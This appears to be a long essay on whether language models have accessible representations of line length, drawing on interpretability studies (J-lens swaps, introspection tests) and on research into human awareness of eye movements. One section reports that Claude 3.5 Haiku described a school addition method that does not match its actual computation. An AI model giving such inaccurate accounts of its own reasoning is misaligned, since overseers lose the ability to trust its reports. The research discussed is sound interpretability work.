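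Letter counts fell in between. After the researchers removed various shortcuts, about half of the signal was present without the question. One shortcut was word length. In their first set of words, a letter that occurred three times was usually in a long word, so length alone predicted the count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. Datta and colleagues kept training and test words separate but didn't correct for such shortcuts, so their probe accuracies may overstate how well the models represent letter counts.

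### A model's account of its own method

A model's account of how it reached an answer may not match its computation, as Anthropic researchers found with addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another determines that the sum ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Haiku presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, while training on the sums themselves shaped the way it adds.

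We would therefore have little reason to believe an answer from Haiku that described counting the characters in a line one by one. However, its mistaken account of addition doesn't show that it lacks the relevant concepts. People have the concept of fifteen even though they can't describe how their brains retrieve the sum of 6 and 9. For the count to be accessible, Haiku's answers need to report the quantity, but not how Haiku arrived at it.

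The same research shows that a model can use a feature in different contexts even if the feature doesn't appear in its explanation. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year in a journal citation, which required adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of the new sum. So even if a character count is missing from a model's reports, it might still be useful for more than line breaks.

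### Changing the count and then asking

A stronger test would change the internal count without changing the text, then check whether the model's answer changes to match. Suppose a model reads a line of 42 characters and then a question about its length. While the model processes the line, a researcher overwrites the model's count with the average state for 60 characters. If the model answers about 60, it probably used the count. If it still answers about 42, it probably worked out the length again from the tokens.

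The line should come before the question. Haiku can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so the question then can't have prompted the original count. The answer would only need to be roughly right, since Haiku's early count is an estimate.

Gurnee and colleagues have already done the first half of this experiment, but they checked only whether the line break changed.

Anthropic has run a similar test on other representations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers told models that they might insert a "thought" into the models' activations, and asked whether the models noticed one. In one example, they inserted a pattern derived from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20% of the time. In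 100 trials without an insertion, the models never reported an inserted thought.

The Anthropic study requires a model's description of its internal state to be "grounded", meaning that the description would change if the state were different. The character count test has the same requirement but is otherwise less demanding, because "this line has 42 characters" is a statement about the line. A model could make it without representing its own inner workings, just as you can report the colour of a wall without knowing anything about your visual system.

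The Anthropic researchers also worried that an inserted pattern might only push the model to say a certain word. They reduced this risk by asking whether the model noticed anything unusual, a question it couldn't answer by only naming the inserted concept. A similar test for the count could ask the model whether the line would fit in a 50-character form field. Changing the count from 42 to 60 should change the answer from yes to no, and neither word is a number. This would also begin to test whether the model can combine the count with a length stated in the question.

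Two studies give some idea of how the test might turn out. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) is about models that count objects in pictures. Pushing a model's activations along a direction found by a probe changed the number it gave, though the effect depended on the set of pictures and the strength of the push. So an internal count can influence a stated number, at least in those models.

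Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, got much less encouraging results with the carries in addition. Probes could read the carries from Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then tried to swap a carry between pairs of problems chosen so that the swap should change only one digit of the answer. When a learned method selected which part of the activations to swap, the model gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of post-training and 12.5% at the end. Directly replacing the activations before the relevant digit never produced the predicted answer. The carry may have been spread across more of the network than these methods changed. Or the model may not add by carrying, a possibility that Haiku's unusual method suggests.

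A failure with the character count would be ambiguous in the same way unless the researcher also checked the line break. If overwriting the count moved the break but left the answer at 42, that would suggest the count controls layout without being available for report, as the machinery view predicts. If both changed, the count would pass the test of access, although it might still fail to recombine as Evans required. For comparison, one could replace the representation of Paris with that of Rome while a model processes a sentence about Paris, then ask which city the sentence mentioned. If the answer were still Paris, the count's failure to change an answer would be a much weaker reason to treat it differently from the city.

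## The reportable part of a model's processing

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic researchers changed the number a model was ready to state and checked whether its line breaks changed too. Nobody has yet done the reverse, changing a model's running count and then asking it how long the line is. The paper's experiment is part of a larger attempt to separate what a model can put into words from everything else it represents. The researchers mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than the one in the line-breaking study.

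The idea comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness. In this theory, specialised systems in the brain do most of their work separately and without awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can read. The researchers looked for something that plays the same role in a language model. They define access purely by function because they take no position on whether models have experiences.

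### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the residual stream at one token can affect every later layer, at that token and the tokens after it, and so change which words the model is likely to produce, immediately or later on. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) uses the average effect of such changes to translate an internal state into a list of words.

Let *hₗ*(*t*) be the vector at layer *l* and token *t*, and let *z*(*t′*) be the final layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian ∂*z*(*t′*)/∂*hₗ*(*t*) is a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when one nudges each number in the earlier vector. The researchers computed these tables on 1,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged them, which gives one matrix for each layer:

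*Jₗ* = average of ∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*hₗ*(*t*) over all passages and all *t′* ≥ *t*

To read a particular state, they multiply it by this matrix and treat the result as if it were the model's final vector:

lens(*hₗ*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jₗhₗ*))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, *W* is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The words at the top of the list are those the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

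The averaging matters because a state can promote a word for accidental reasons on any one prompt. Suppose a user asks a model to answer "A" if a text is in Spanish. The model's representation of Spanish then makes "A" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated passages, that effect disappears and the link to the word "Spanish" remains.

The logit lens is the same calculation without *Jₗ*. The J-lens produces meaningful words at earlier layers than the logit lens does, although its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

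### J-space

The J-lens gives each token its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so you could build any state from enough of these vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define J-space as the states you can build by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Most states lie only partly in J-space, and the part inside never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

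The researchers' main intervention is a swap. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measure how strongly a state points along each word's J-lens vector, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

Researchers tested J-space for five properties that people's conscious thoughts seem to have. If J-space has these properties, a model should be able to report what is in it, control its contents when instructed, reason with them, and use the same contents for many purposes. The model should also be able to do routine work without J-space.

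### Reporting, holding in mind and reasoning

To test whether Sonnet 4.5 could report part of its processing, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name that sport. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

This result doesn't show that J-space matters more than the rest of the model's representation of a sport. To test that, the researchers recorded how the model represents various concepts when a user asks about them, and split each representation into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. The J-space part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance. But replacing it with the J-space part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the part outside J-space with an equally large swap.

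If most of the representation of an ordinary concept lies outside J-space, then J-space looks like the small part of many representations that the model can report. It can't be the place where a model keeps its concepts, with only machinery outside it.

To test control, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" as it copied. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though the model wrote only the sentence. When they told it to ignore a concept, that concept appeared less often than when they told it to think about the concept, but more often than when the prompt didn't mention it.

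The test of reasoning used prompts with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens while it worked out the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Over 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the answer that fits the new middle step in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

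The model seems to use the animal to find the number, because swapping "spider" took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

### One representation, many questions

If many parts of a model can read J-space, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes swapping "France" for "China" in four prompts. The model then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan.

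This is the sort of evidence that Evans's generality constraint requires, since one representation of a country combines with several different predicates. But while swaps between countries gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, swaps between number words gave it in none of 48. Across all four categories, which also included months and animals, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

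Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure with numbers. The model may calculate with small whole numbers outside J-space, or its working representation of a number may not line up with the vector for the number word. Either would be a reason to doubt that the J-lens can find a character count.

### What survives without J-space

The researchers also tested the model on fourteen tasks with most of J-space's contents deleted. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say.

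Even the heaviest deletion hardly affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a sentence is grammatical, classify its sentiment or find an answer in a passage. It still wrote fluently. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero, and it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets. It did much better on mathematical word problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the steps from the text instead of holding them in J-space.

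On simple recall, the model could still pick a fact from a list of options, but it did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions to which it had to produce the answers itself. So the distinction between recalling and reasoning doesn't neatly separate the tasks that need J-space from those that don't. The researchers suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass J-space by definition, so we need an independent reason to call a task automatic. For line wrapping, a good reason is that a model gets so much practice at it in training.

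Another experiment compared routine and deliberate uses of the same information. The researchers gave the model eight passages, one in Spanish, and swapped the name of each passage's language for another while the model read the question. When "French" replaced "Spanish", the model said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed a French sentence in the middle. "Spanish" was in the lens during all of these tasks, so the word can be present without affecting what the model does. However, the swap covered only the question, so the model could still have identified the language from the passage itself.

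### Forty-six characters

The experiment on character counts used eleven passages with wrapped lines. The model had to continue the passage, state the character count, or give the first letter of the count written as a word. The researchers replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties at every token. The results for one passage were as follows.

| Task | Number words in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
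|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break in about the right place | Same line break |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern. Number words were almost entirely absent while the model wrapped lines, but appeared when a question required them. The swap reliably changed the answers to both kinds of question but did not change the line breaks.

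The first-letter question is the most informative. If the swap only made the model more likely to output a number in the sixties, that would explain the change from 46 to 65, but not the change from F to S. The model must have used the number to work out its first letter. It could both report a length and combine it with information about spelling, which is more than anyone had shown for the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

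The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it seems. If number words are absent from J-space while the model wraps lines, the two amounts being swapped are probably both close to zero, so swapping them changes almost nothing. The experiment confirms that wrapping doesn't need a number word, but the lens results had already suggested this.

It also leaves open where the number in J-space comes from. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues write that the same underlying information serves all three tasks. This is true in the sense that the answer depends on the same text, but they didn't change the count that the model uses for wrapping, so they can't tell whether the model copied that count into J-space or counted again because of the question. Running the line-breaking study's intervention on Sonnet 4.5 would help. If overwriting the count on its own curve turned "forty" into "sixty" in the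 lens, the number in J-space would come from that count.

The illusion of length in Haiku affected both line breaks and explicit answers, which gives some reason to expect that result. Together with the swaps, it suggests that a model makes a rough estimate of length early, uses it directly for layout, and turns it into a number word only when the task requires one. This is a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from two different models.

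### What this does to the two views

Someone who holds the machinery view would naturally say that the model has two representations of length. One lies on a curve and controls line breaks. The other is a number word, which the model can report and reason with, and on this view only the number word could be a concept. A typesetter's ability to see that a line is full might differ in the same way from her belief that it has 46 characters.

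Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare line wrapping to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing. The comparison is imperfect because asking a blindsight patient what is there doesn't make the object visible, whereas asking Sonnet 4.5 for the count does bring a number into J-space. In this respect, line wrapping is closer to the feeling of your shoes, which you can ignore until someone mentions it.

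The experiment with Spanish makes it harder for the machinery view to treat counts as a special case. The model also seems to use the language of a passage in two ways, since it can keep writing in Spanish while answering that the language is French. If its representation of Spanish is still a concept despite this split, the same split can't by itself disqualify the count. However, "Spanish" is in J-space whether or not anyone asks about the language, while the character count appears there only when someone asks for it.

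Grammar behaves more like the count. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage in the past tense, its prediction fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. So one of Stich's own examples of a subdoxastic state can evidently become reportable in a model.

To test how much an instruction changes a model's processing, the researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and made similar requests about tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The words for the imagined property became much more active in J-space. But the reading of a probe for the property itself, with the probe's J-space part removed, shifted by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property shifted it by three to six. If counts work the same way, telling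 a model about an unseen label at the start of a line might change the count it would state without changing the count it uses to place line breaks. The model was only asked to imagine these properties, though, and an instruction it took as fact could have a different effect.

### Bookkeeping outside J-space

In a separate analysis, researchers sorted the features from a sparse autoencoder by how sharply the J-lens linked them to a few words. After they set aside features that simply make the model say the next word, at most about 15% of the features passed the threshold for being in J-space. One feature that passed responds to limits and ranges of numbers, and its top words are forms of "limit" in several languages.

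Features with weak links to words were mostly about syntax and the surface of the text. Examples include a feature for the variable in a countdown loop, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call many of these "bookkeeping features" and say that they "encode no nameable concept". But their own descriptions name what these features encode, and a programmer can think about a loop variable. The analysis shows that these features don't make the model more likely to output any particular word, which is a fact about the features themselves rather than about what they represent.

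The swap experiments don't cover token position or nesting depth. To test depth, a researcher could give a model nested code and ask it either to close the brackets or to say how many are open. Both views can allow number words to be absent from J-space while the model closes the brackets. They differ on what should happen if the researcher changes the internal state the model uses to close them. On the concept view, the number in J-space and the model's answer should change too. On the machinery view, only the brackets should change, because the model would get its answer some other way. Larger models, though, may have no single state of this kind to change.

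The same reasoning applies to a question about how far through a text the model is. One hint that rough position can enter J-space is that, while Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exact token position seems much less likely to appear, even on request, since people hardly ever write about it.

### The invited commentaries

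Anthropic published three invited commentaries from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is also available separately as *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), by Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They call the discovery of J-space a landmark in consciousness research, and single out the character count as a neat demonstration of how information that is used automatically can become accessible on demand.

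Dehaene and Naccache also describe several ways J-space differs from the brain's workspace. J-space has no dedicated cells, and nothing in a transformer corresponds to the loops that sustain activity in the brain. J-space also seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. But in later tests, when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer.

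They had a further doubt about "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the brain's workspace. In response, the Anthropic team blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. Early layers followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the model mostly settled on one country or the other.

These comparisons matter much more for whether a model is conscious than for whether a count is accessible, but one test that Dehaene and Naccache propose is relevant to counts. In people, linking two events a second or two apart seems to require awareness. In preliminary results, deleting J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word of a sequence from the first when other words came between them, but not when the two were adjacent. J-space may help to bridge gaps, but it can't be needed for every gap, because line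 wrapping also depends on text from many tokens back and works without number words in J-space.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who work on AI consciousness and welfare, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are accessible. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms by which they enter it and have effects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace. They think the evidence strongly supports the first claim but is not conclusive for the other two.

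The Anthropic team found that the next layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Butlin and colleagues reply that the J-lens picks out directions with large effects on the model's output, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the model too. If J-space is only a collection of accessible states, each with its own mechanism, then a count could be available for questions about length but for nothing else. The first-letter result shows one further use, which isn't enough to rule this out.

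The remaining commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for the intermediate steps of a calculation, and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He also explains why some information might stay out of this memory. When many parts of a network produce and use a concept, it is useful for them to share one direction, but when one circuit produces information that only one other circuit reads, the two can use a private format. A character count used only for line breaks would fit the private case, and the shared length trackers in Llama would fit it less well.

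Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps changed the model's reports only weakly, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked. In questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to experimental error or a less capable model.

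The experiments he lists don't include the one on character counts. That experiment in particular needs repeating on other models, because the failure on arithmetic and the 48 failed swaps of number words in Claude suggest that the method is least reliable with numbers.

### What a lens made of words could miss

The J-lens can only find directions that correspond to single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read about an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "black", because the whole word takes more than one token. "Photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". Nanda points out that many models split "22" into two tokens but may well have a single direction for twenty-two, which the lens would miss.

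Work on Qwen by Nanda's team shows that what the lens can reveal depends heavily on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one for "what does it mean". In early results, the lens showed these phrases when the model read sentences whose genre or context was unclear. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states but lack single tokens that would let the lens show them.

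Butlin and colleagues suggest that the model's real workspace may contain representations that match no token, such as one for a dog as the one acting and another for a dog as the one acted on. If so, the workspace could also contain graded representations of length, such as "nearly full" or "about 40 characters", that the J-lens can't display.

There is some evidence that a graded quantity can show up as a cluster of words. When the researchers told a model to count characters silently, the lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". This looks like an approximate length spread over the nearest available words, which may also explain why the swap turned 46 into 65 and not 66. But the results depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. On Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true length ranged from 14% to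 56%.

The lens can detect a length once the model has started to treat it as a number, but it is much less clear that the lens could detect the count used for wrapping. In Haiku, that count forms in the first few layers, and the signal that the line is nearly full appears about a third of the way through. If Sonnet 4.5 is similar, most of this happens in the layers where the J-lens produces noise. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something the lens fails to read.

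They also built a "template lens" that can handle longer words. It averages the model's states just before a given word would come next and compares them with the states before other words. It correctly showed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", and one could also give it phrases such as "almost full". But someone still has to supply the words or phrases, and the lens would find a sense of length only if that sense resembled the model's state when it is about to use them.

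Even with a perfect lens, being in J-space would not be the same as being accessible. In Stich's example, a woman has a belief about her mother's maiden name even while she is thinking of something else, because she could say the name if asked. By that standard, the lack of number words in J-space while a model wraps its lines doesn't show that the model lacks access to the count. Access depends on whether the model would use the count itself to answer if asked for the number.

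## The comparison with eye movements in reading

One argument for the machinery view is that a model's character count is like the distance a reader's brain works out before each saccade. We can check how alike they are because psychologists have measured saccades in characters of text and tested what people know about their own eye movements.

### How the eyes aim at a word

A reader's eyes most often land near the middle of a word, but the exact spot depends on where the saccade started. Cutter, Drieghe and Liversedge (2018), in *Reading sentences of uniform word length*, summarise the classic measurements, which McConkie and three colleagues published in 1988. When a saccade started seven characters from the middle of a word, the eyes landed in the middle on average. For each character farther away, the landing point shifted 0.4 characters towards the start of the word, and for each character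 closer, it shifted 0.4 characters towards the end. A saccade that starts *d* characters from the middle of a word therefore covers, on average, about

0.6*d* + 2.8 characters.

When the middle of a word is 10 characters away, the eyes move 8.8 characters and land a little short of it, but when it is 4 characters away, they move 5.2 and land a little past it.

This pattern falls between two simpler ones. If the eyes always landed in the middle of the word, the starting point would make no difference. If they always jumped the same distance, moving the starting point by one character would move the landing point by one character. In an earlier technical report, *Eye Movement Control During Reading*, McConkie, Kerr and colleagues (1987) put the shift at about half a character, based on 43,668 fixations by students reading a novel. Word length made very little difference once they measured distances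 from the middle of the word.

They concluded that where the eyes first land in a word is "largely free from cognitive control". They had considered whether readers jump further into a word after recognising its first letters, but readers recognise few letters more than seven or eight characters ahead, and the landing point kept shifting at the same rate beyond that distance.

### Why the eyes miss

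McConkie and his colleagues blamed a general bias in muscle control. When a task calls for movements of various lengths, people tend to make the short ones too long and the long ones too short. A 1985 experiment had seemed to find this bias in eye movements.

In *No Evidence for a Saccadic Range Effect*, Nuthmann, Vitu and colleagues (2016) tried to reproduce the effect in three experiments. In two of them, a target at a fixed distance was the farthest in one set of trials, the middle one in another and the nearest in a third. If the eyes were biased towards the average distance, they should have fallen short of the target in the first set and overshot it in the third. The eyes did neither, and the researchers found no such bias in any of their tasks.

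One alternative is that the eyes move toward the centre of gravity of the letters ahead, regardless of which words they belong to. Another is that the brain makes a Bayesian estimate of the word's position by combining an uncertain view of it with expectations about where words usually are. The difference matters for the comparison with a model's count, because on the Bayesian account the brain represents a word's position and can get it wrong, much as Haiku's estimate of a line's length can be wrong. If the centre-of-gravity account is right, the brain can aim a saccade without picking out a word.

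Cutter and colleagues think the 1988 account is wrong for a different reason. It assumes readers of English have one preferred jump of about seven characters. Cutter and colleagues gave people some sentences made entirely of three-letter words, such as "the sad boy had not had any fun all day", and others made entirely of four- or five-letter words. The preferred jump was 4.5 characters for three-letter words and 6.3 for five-letter words, even though the sentences came in random order. The preferred jump was nearly the same when two words of equal length were neighbours in a mixed sentence. They conclude that the brain works out a new distance for each jump, using the lengths of the current word and the next one.

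A reader's brain may keep its own bookkeeping variables, which it updates with every fixation and which have little to do with what the words mean. *Linguistic processes do not beat visuo-motor constraints* (Albrengues, Lavigne and colleagues, 2019) reports which words 40 people's eyes skipped as they read French sentences. For four-letter test words, moving the eyes' starting point by six letters changed the estimated chance of a skip by 72 percentage points. The chance differed by 12 points between the rarest and most common words, and by 5 points between the least and most predictable. When the analysis included the other words in the sentences, frequency mattered more (up to 34 points), but still only about half as much as the starting point. Word length also had a much larger effect than frequency. So meaning has some influence on eye movements, but far less than the layout of the text.

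### From one line to the next

The eye movement most like a line break is the return sweep, the long saccade from the end of one line to the start of the next. According to *Are the differences between intra-line and return-sweep fixation durations* (Parker, Tao and Vasilev, 2025), return sweeps typically start 4 to 8 characters before the end of the line. They fall short of their target 40 to 60% of the time, and the eyes then make a small correction to the left.

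The last fixation on a line is usually shorter than the others. To test whether this depends on language, Parker and colleagues had the same people read paragraphs and scan rows of the letter "z" in the same layout. The last fixation was shorter by a similar amount in both tasks. This suggests that the effect comes mainly from vision or eye control, although other studies have found that the frequency of a line's last word also affects how long people look at it.

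Readers and Haiku both deal with the ends of lines, but a reader can see where a line ends, while Haiku has to count characters to find out.

### What people know about their own eye movements

*People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements* (Clarke, Mahon and colleagues, 2017) describes three tests of whether people are aware of their own eye movements. In one, people searched crowded pictures from the *Where's Wally?* books, then saw the pictures again with two gaze paths drawn on them and tried to pick out their own. When the other path came from someone searching for the same thing, they did no better than chance. When the other person had been searching for something else, they did better, with up to 77% correct. They had probably worked out from each path what the searcher was looking for and remembered their own target.

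In another experiment, people looked at a photograph for three seconds, named about five objects in it, and then said whether they had looked directly at a particular object. The researchers estimated that people would say yes 33% of the time for an object they had looked at but not named, and 63% of the time for one they had named but not looked at. People seem to have answered mostly from their memory of what was in the picture.

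The third experiment made the question as easy as possible. People moved their eyes to a single target and immediately watched a replay of either their own eye movement or someone else's, knowing beforehand that they would have to say whose it was. On average, they were right 52% of the time, and only 5 of the 28 people did better than chance. They tended to say that accurate movements were their own and that movements that had overshot and doubled back were someone else's, regardless of who had made them.

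People can sometimes tell that their eyes have gone to the wrong place. Mahon, Clarke and Hunt (2018), in *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, asked people to look straight at an orange circle among red ones. On many trials an extra red circle suddenly appeared, and people often looked at that first. They reported only about a quarter of their errors, although they were usually right when they did report one. Two of the researchers took part in the first experiment and also missed most of their errors. An earlier study found that people noticed about two-thirds of such errors, perhaps because errors were rarer in that study and so stood out more.

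An error that people didn't notice could still affect what they did next. In a second experiment, the orange circle and the extra circle each contained a letter C, and people said which way the C in the orange circle faced. They were slower if the C in the extra circle faced the other way. This delay was about the same whether or not they knew they had looked at the extra circle. Mahon and colleagues take the delay as a sign that people's attention had gone to the extra circle, so attention doesn't seem to be enough for people to be able to report an eye movement.

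*In pursuit of saccade awareness* (Klanke, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) studied the small saccades that help the eyes keep up with a moving object. The display included striped bands that were normally invisible but could appear when a saccade briefly held them still on the retina. People saw the bands more often when they had made one of these saccades, but they were still almost completely unable to tell that they had made one, and training didn't help.

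None of these experiments involved reading. The saccades that Klanke and colleagues studied are also harder to control than ordinary ones, since anyone can decide to look at the last word on a page. Readers probably know just as little about the exact lengths of their saccades, but these studies don't test that directly.

### How close the comparison is

Stich could have used eye movements as another example of subdoxastic states, alongside binocular disparity. Clarke and colleagues point out that people are slower to look again at places they have already searched, which shows that the brain stores information about where the eyes have been. The brain also learns from its errors. If a target repeatedly jumps to the same new place during a saccade, people's eyes begin to aim for that place, even though they don't notice the jumps.

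Line wrapping in a language model has much in common with eye movements in reading. Sonnet 4.5 can place line breaks without number words in its J-space, and models learn to count characters from their errors in predicting text, without anyone explaining how. Both systems are specialised, though less than they first appear. People use the same eyes to read novels, search pictures and follow moving objects. In Llama, the attention heads that count down to the end of a sentence also respond near the ends of tweets and table cells.

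The comparison is weaker for reports. People are bad at describing a saccade even right after making it, whereas Sonnet 4.5 could say that a line had 46 characters, and Haiku can judge which of two pieces of text is shorter. But these reports may not come from the count that controls line breaks. In the experiments with pictures, people likewise gave some correct answers about their eye movements by remembering or inferring something else.

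Comparing a model's knowledge of a line with people's knowledge of their eye movements is also a little unfair. A character count represents a property of the text, so its closest counterpart in a reader is the brain's estimate of the distance to the next word. The awareness experiments tested people's knowledge of the eye movement that followed this estimate. A reader who can't describe her last eye movement can still look at two words and say roughly how far apart they are.

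We don't know whether she would use the same estimate that guides her eyes. People seem not to when a target jumps during a saccade. Their eyes usually correct for the jump, yet they rarely notice that anything moved. The information that guides their eyes is evidently more up to date than the information they can report. This is the best support eye movements give the machinery view, because the brain uses the position of something in the world without making it available for report.

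### Running out of room on a card

Reading also differs from line breaking in its purpose. A saccade takes in text without changing the page. If a return sweep falls short, the reader loses a fraction of a second, and nobody else can tell. A line break is part of what the model writes. As Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out, a line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. The model chooses between a line break and the word "aluminum" the same way it chooses between two words. It also reads its own line breaks later, when it estimates the width of the document.

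A person writing a birthday card is therefore a closer match than a reader. She sees how much room is left on the line and either fits the next word in or starts a new line. Haiku also compares the room left with the length of the next word. The main difference is that the writer can see the gap, so she doesn't need to know how many characters she has already written. Someone typing with their eyes shut would be more like the model, because they would need to keep track of that number.

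Gurnee and colleagues use the card as an example of something that people do almost completely subconsciously. This is probably true of most lines on most cards. But a writer who is about to run out of room usually notices, and she can write smaller, turn the card over, or put "Love" where she had meant to put "With warmest wishes". She can also say why she did it. Unlike the space left on the card, the lengths of her saccades don't figure in her plans.

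The card example therefore supports the machinery view less than the reading example does. If the model's sense of the remaining space is like the writer's, the model might be able to use it for planning when needed. We could test this by asking a model to finish a message on a last line with room for only 12 more characters. If the model chose a shorter way to say the same thing, it would be using the remaining space to decide what to write, as well as where to break the line. Llama's ten-word sentences are a step in this direction, because the model had to reach "telescope" at the right point. But the experiments showed only that its countdown affects when the final word comes, not that it affects which words come before it.

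A defender of the machinery view could reply that the writer's visual sense of the gap, which guides her hand on every line, may not be a thought, even if it sometimes makes her think that she is running out of room.

### Having both

People have a concept of line length as well as the machinery for dealing with lines. A book designer can decide that 90 characters is too long for a line, compare two editions, or wonder how long the lines were in a book that no longer exists. She can combine the concept freely with her other concepts, as Evans required. But having the concept doesn't stop her own return sweeps from falling short, and a child can read fluently without ever having thought about line length.

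A model may also have both, as the number-word swaps in Sonnet 4.5 suggest. The length illusion in Haiku is a sign that the two are connected. They are connected in people too, since the designer can tell that a line is long by looking at it.

This makes it harder to interpret the experiment of changing the count and then asking the model for the length. If the answer changed, we would know that the count affects the answer, but not that the count is the concept, because what people see affects what they think without being the same thing. To find out whether the model has one representation or two, we would also have to look at how it represents lines that aren't in its input.

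There is already some reason to expect two representations, because Haiku's count is tied to the current line. Suppose the model reads "The heading on page nine is 42 characters long" when the line it is reading has reached 17 characters. The count must be about 17 for the model to predict when the line will end. If the model also understands the sentence, it must represent the 42 somewhere else. The second representation could have a similar curved shape, as the one for line width does, and the model might convert one into the other. It would still be a better candidate for the model's concept of line length than the count, because it can represent the length of a line the model has never read.

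## What follows for the claim that models think in human terms

An estimate of how much of what a model represents also has a place in human thought can depend heavily on whether it includes the character count and similar bookkeeping variables. The best-known relevant studies hardly mention these variables. They are mostly about whether a model's representations are abstract, or whether they resemble those of other models.

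### Features shared across languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and features for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and helped select the word. The researchers classed 27 of the features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active for all three prompts.

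The researchers also replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used, although the new features had to be set to several times their normal strength. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat also worked in all three languages.

Lindsey and colleagues measured how common such features are by comparing paragraphs with their translations. At each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the start and end of the network were mostly specific to one language. Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. However, the shared features were more strongly connected to English output words than to those in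 other languages.

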